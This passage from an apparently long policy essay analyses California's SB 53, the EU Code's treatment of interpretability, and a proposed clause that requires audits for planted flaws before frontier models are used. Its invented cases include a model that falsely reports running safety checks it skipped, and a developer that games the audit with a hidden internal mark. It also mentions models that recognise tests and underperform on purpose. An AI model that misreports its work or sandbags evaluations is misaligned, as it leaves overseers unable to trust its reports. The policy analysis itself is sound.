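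Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The second argument is better, because a promise hardly binds a company that can wait until it has to keep the promise to decide what it means.

A court that accepted OpenAI's reading would still have to decide whether the model met the condition of long-range autonomy, which OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure. The company relied instead on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks independently.

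The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the dispute has apparently not led to a public ruling. If it did, the good-faith exception wouldn't necessarily protect OpenAI. The exception covers misleading statements, and a company that honestly misreads its own framework can still fail to comply with it.

Standards usually become clearer as courts decide cases, but the Midas Project, customers and competitors can't sue under SB 53. If the Attorney General doesn't sue, no court decides what the framework meant, and the next company can use the same defence.

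California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not the penalty section of SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

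Older, general laws may give a court more power over an AI company than SB 53, which California wrote for such companies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is seeking restitution, any profits from the alleged practices, $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and court orders to stop the practices. SB 53 provides only a fine for breaking a framework.

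### Do such laws reward vague promises?

SB 53 probably encourages vague promises to some extent. A company that promises to run a named test before every release breaks the law if it skips one, but it is much harder to catch if it promises only "appropriate testing". The law treats both promises as adequate if they address the required subject. A commenter under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* saw a similar problem with the ban on misleading statements, which gives companies a reason to say less about catastrophic risk. The good-faith exception reduces this pressure, but a cautious lawyer would still advise saying nothing.

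The fines are also small compared with what keeping a promise can cost. In an earlier example, keeping one cost a company $500 million. At $1 million per violation, the state would have to prove 500 violations before the fines matched that cost. The law therefore affects a large developer mainly through its reputation, which vague wording also protects.

SB 53 makes it harder for a company to weaken a promise silently, because the company has to publish its reasons. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework dropped a testing duty and left this out of its list of changes, which would be riskier now. But a company decides what reasons to give, and nobody has to find them convincing. It also has 30 days to publish them, and the model could change a lot in that time.

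Legislators could borrow a principle from insurance law, where courts often read an ambiguous policy against the insurer because the insurer wrote it and could have been clearer. A law could likewise adopt the more protective reading of an ambiguous safety framework and ignore any clarification the company publishes after applying to use the model. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to fix its wording early. Companies might respond by promising less, so the law would also have to set minimum requirements for every framework.

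### What the EU's Code requires on interpretability

The Code's safety chapter could have included interpretability in such a minimum, but it does not require companies to use interpretability methods. It lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" among dozens of possible sources of risk that companies should consider. Its examples of evaluation methods mostly test behaviour, such as question sets, benchmarks and attempts to provoke the model into misbehaving.

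The Code helps people who want to look inside a model. Evaluators must have adequate access, including "as appropriate" to the model's internal activity and its gradients, which show how small internal changes would alter its output. They should also have enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A company can refuse internal access, but it would have to argue that such access isn't appropriate.

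After a serious incident, the company must also analyse the root cause, including what contributed to the model's outputs. This resembles Hubinger's proposal that developers explain failures after they happen. But the Code mentions inputs and failed safeguards as contributing factors, so a company could probably complete the analysis without studying the model's internal computation.

One argument for leaving interpretability out, raised in discussions of the third draft, was that the Code was supposed to concern outcomes and the techniques weren't yet good enough to make compulsory. Amodei made much the same argument against a legal mandate. The drafters were wary of fixed measures more generally. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the numerical performance indicators of earlier drafts and ruled them out for the final text.

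The argument was right against prescribing a technique, but it doesn't justify leaving out every duty connected with understanding. Without deciding which tools work, the drafters could have required companies to disclose which internal evidence they examined and whether it changed any conclusion.

The Code might still come to require interpretability without anyone amending it. Companies must use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, and the Code's definition of deception includes a model recognising a test and deliberately doing badly on it. In 2026 Anthropic used interpretability to find models recognising tests without saying so. The AI Office could reasonably argue that such checks are now part of the state of the art. A developer could reply that one company's research doesn't establish that, and the Code has no annex that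 settles the question.

### A full clause

A drafter could combine these designs so that each compensates for another's weakness. The following clause keeps the open aim from earlier, adds a planted-flaw audit as a safe harbour, and puts the audit's details in an annex that expires.

> 1. A developer may not use a frontier model, inside or outside the company, until the Model Assessment Panel approves that use. The developer must show, with high confidence, that the model will not deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it in that use. Its staff must be able to explain why in terms an outside expert can check. Testing in a closed environment that the panel has inspected does not count as use.
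> 2. The developer may rely on any method, but its evidence must go beyond the model's behaviour in tests. It must submit every relevant result, including failed audits and known faults in earlier models, and state what finding would prove its argument wrong.
> 3. The panel will presume that the developer has met paragraphs 1 and 2 if auditors pass the test in the annex and then, using the same methods, find no serious flaw in the unaltered model. The panel may set this presumption aside if it publishes evidence that those methods miss flaws that arose naturally.
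> 4. No member of the panel may work for a developer or invest in one. The panel chooses the auditors, pays them from a levy on all developers and publishes reasons for every decision.
> 5. The panel must decide within 60 days of receiving complete evidence. It may extend this deadline once, by 60 days. If it misses the deadline, the developer may not use the model but may ask a court to order a decision.
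> 6. A developer that uses a model without approval or withholds evidence must stop using the model and pay up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.
> 7. The annex expires after 12 months. The panel may replace it sooner. When no annex is in force, every other paragraph still applies.
> 8. The panel may not make the annex easier to satisfy until it has published its reasons and evidence and allowed 60 days for comment.
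>
> *Annex.* A public laboratory hides one flaw in each of 61 copies of the model, using at least four training methods, and trains 29 more copies on harmless material. The auditors must find 59 of the flaws and raise no false alarm about the other 29 copies. A find counts only if the auditors locate the flaw's cause inside the model and remove the flaw by changing that cause. A developer may take the test once for each model.

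The numbers, which come from the earlier calculation of how many flaws a test needs, are hard to meet. Auditors who find 97 per cent of planted flaws and wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless copies would pass only about 54 per cent of the time. A developer that fails has to persuade the panel under the open standard instead. Such a strict test would be unfair if failing meant a ban.

Auditors may find a flaw by any method, including talking to the model, but they must then confirm its cause by examining the model's internals. This requirement resolves one ambiguity in the simple eight-out-of-ten clause and prevents auditors from satisfying the annex with behavioural testing alone.

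No published audit, including AuditBench, comes close to the pass mark, so no developer would qualify for the safe harbour in 2026. Every developer would have to satisfy the panel directly, and the panel might refuse most capable models. A legislature that disliked this could lower the pass mark, but it would then be presuming that developers understood their models because they had passed a test that did not show this.

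The expiry date has a similar purpose. If the panel is too busy or too divided to write a new annex, developers lose the safe harbour but still have a duty to understand the model. Those who want the safe harbour back therefore have a reason to help the panel write a better test.

### Three invented developers

Ashdown wants to sell a model that writes and runs software. The auditors find 60 of the 61 planted flaws and raise no false alarms. They then find that the real model sometimes reports running safety checks it skipped. Ashdown removes the fault by retraining. If the retrained version counts as a different model, the test must start again with 90 new copies. The panel decides that the change was small enough that the auditors need only re-examine the real model, and it approves the sale on day 50.

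Three months later, Ashdown wants the model to help train its successor. Ashdown must apply again because the first approval covered only customers' software, and sabotage during training could do far more damage. That approval also didn't prove the model was safe, because the auditors could have missed a natural flaw.

Brackley tries to pass without understanding its model. It first trains the model so that any further training leaves an obvious mark in the model's internal activity, intending the mark to lead auditors to the planted flaws. This fails because the laboratory also trained the 29 harmless copies, so they carry the mark too, and auditors who trust it would flag all of them.

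Brackley then finds a way to make the mark appear only after training on bad behaviour. Its auditors find 60 flaws and flag no harmless copies, so they satisfy the annex. But Brackley also had to submit the known faults of its previous model. The panel has the auditors look for the causes of 20 faults that customers discovered, and they find the causes of only three. It publishes this result and sets the presumption aside. Investigators later find messages in which Brackley's engineers discuss the mark, which the company never disclosed. Brackley has a turnover of $20 billion, so it could owe up to $600 million.

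A more careful cheat might also have left the customers' complaints out of the file. The panel might then have approved the model, and only an employee could easily have exposed the trick. SB 53 protects some staff who report a serious danger or a violation, and a law containing this clause would need to offer similar protection.

Corley has a better method than the one in the annex. The method can trace a behaviour to the training data that caused it, but Corley builds its models in an unusual way, so the usual auditing tools don't work on them. Corley would fail under a pure rule. Instead, it tests its method by asking outside experts to choose 40 behaviours, naming the data responsible for each, and training small models without those data. The behaviour disappears in 36 of the 40 cases.

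The panel can't tell how far results from small models apply to the full-sized one, so it extends its review and asks two outside teams to repeat the work. One succeeds, but the other can't get the method to work. On day 115 the panel lets Corley sell the model for summarising documents, where a hidden aim could do little harm, but refuses to let it operate other companies' computer systems. The panel publishes its reasons, so the next developer knows it needs evidence from a full-sized model. When the annex expires, the panel can add a test based on Corley's method.

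But Corley waited 65 days longer than Ashdown and got approval only for the less valuable use. If each day of delay cost it $5 million in sales, using the new method cost it $325 million. Another developer might therefore stay with the standard audit, even if its own researchers had a better one. The panel could reduce that cost by assessing new methods before any company's model depended on them.
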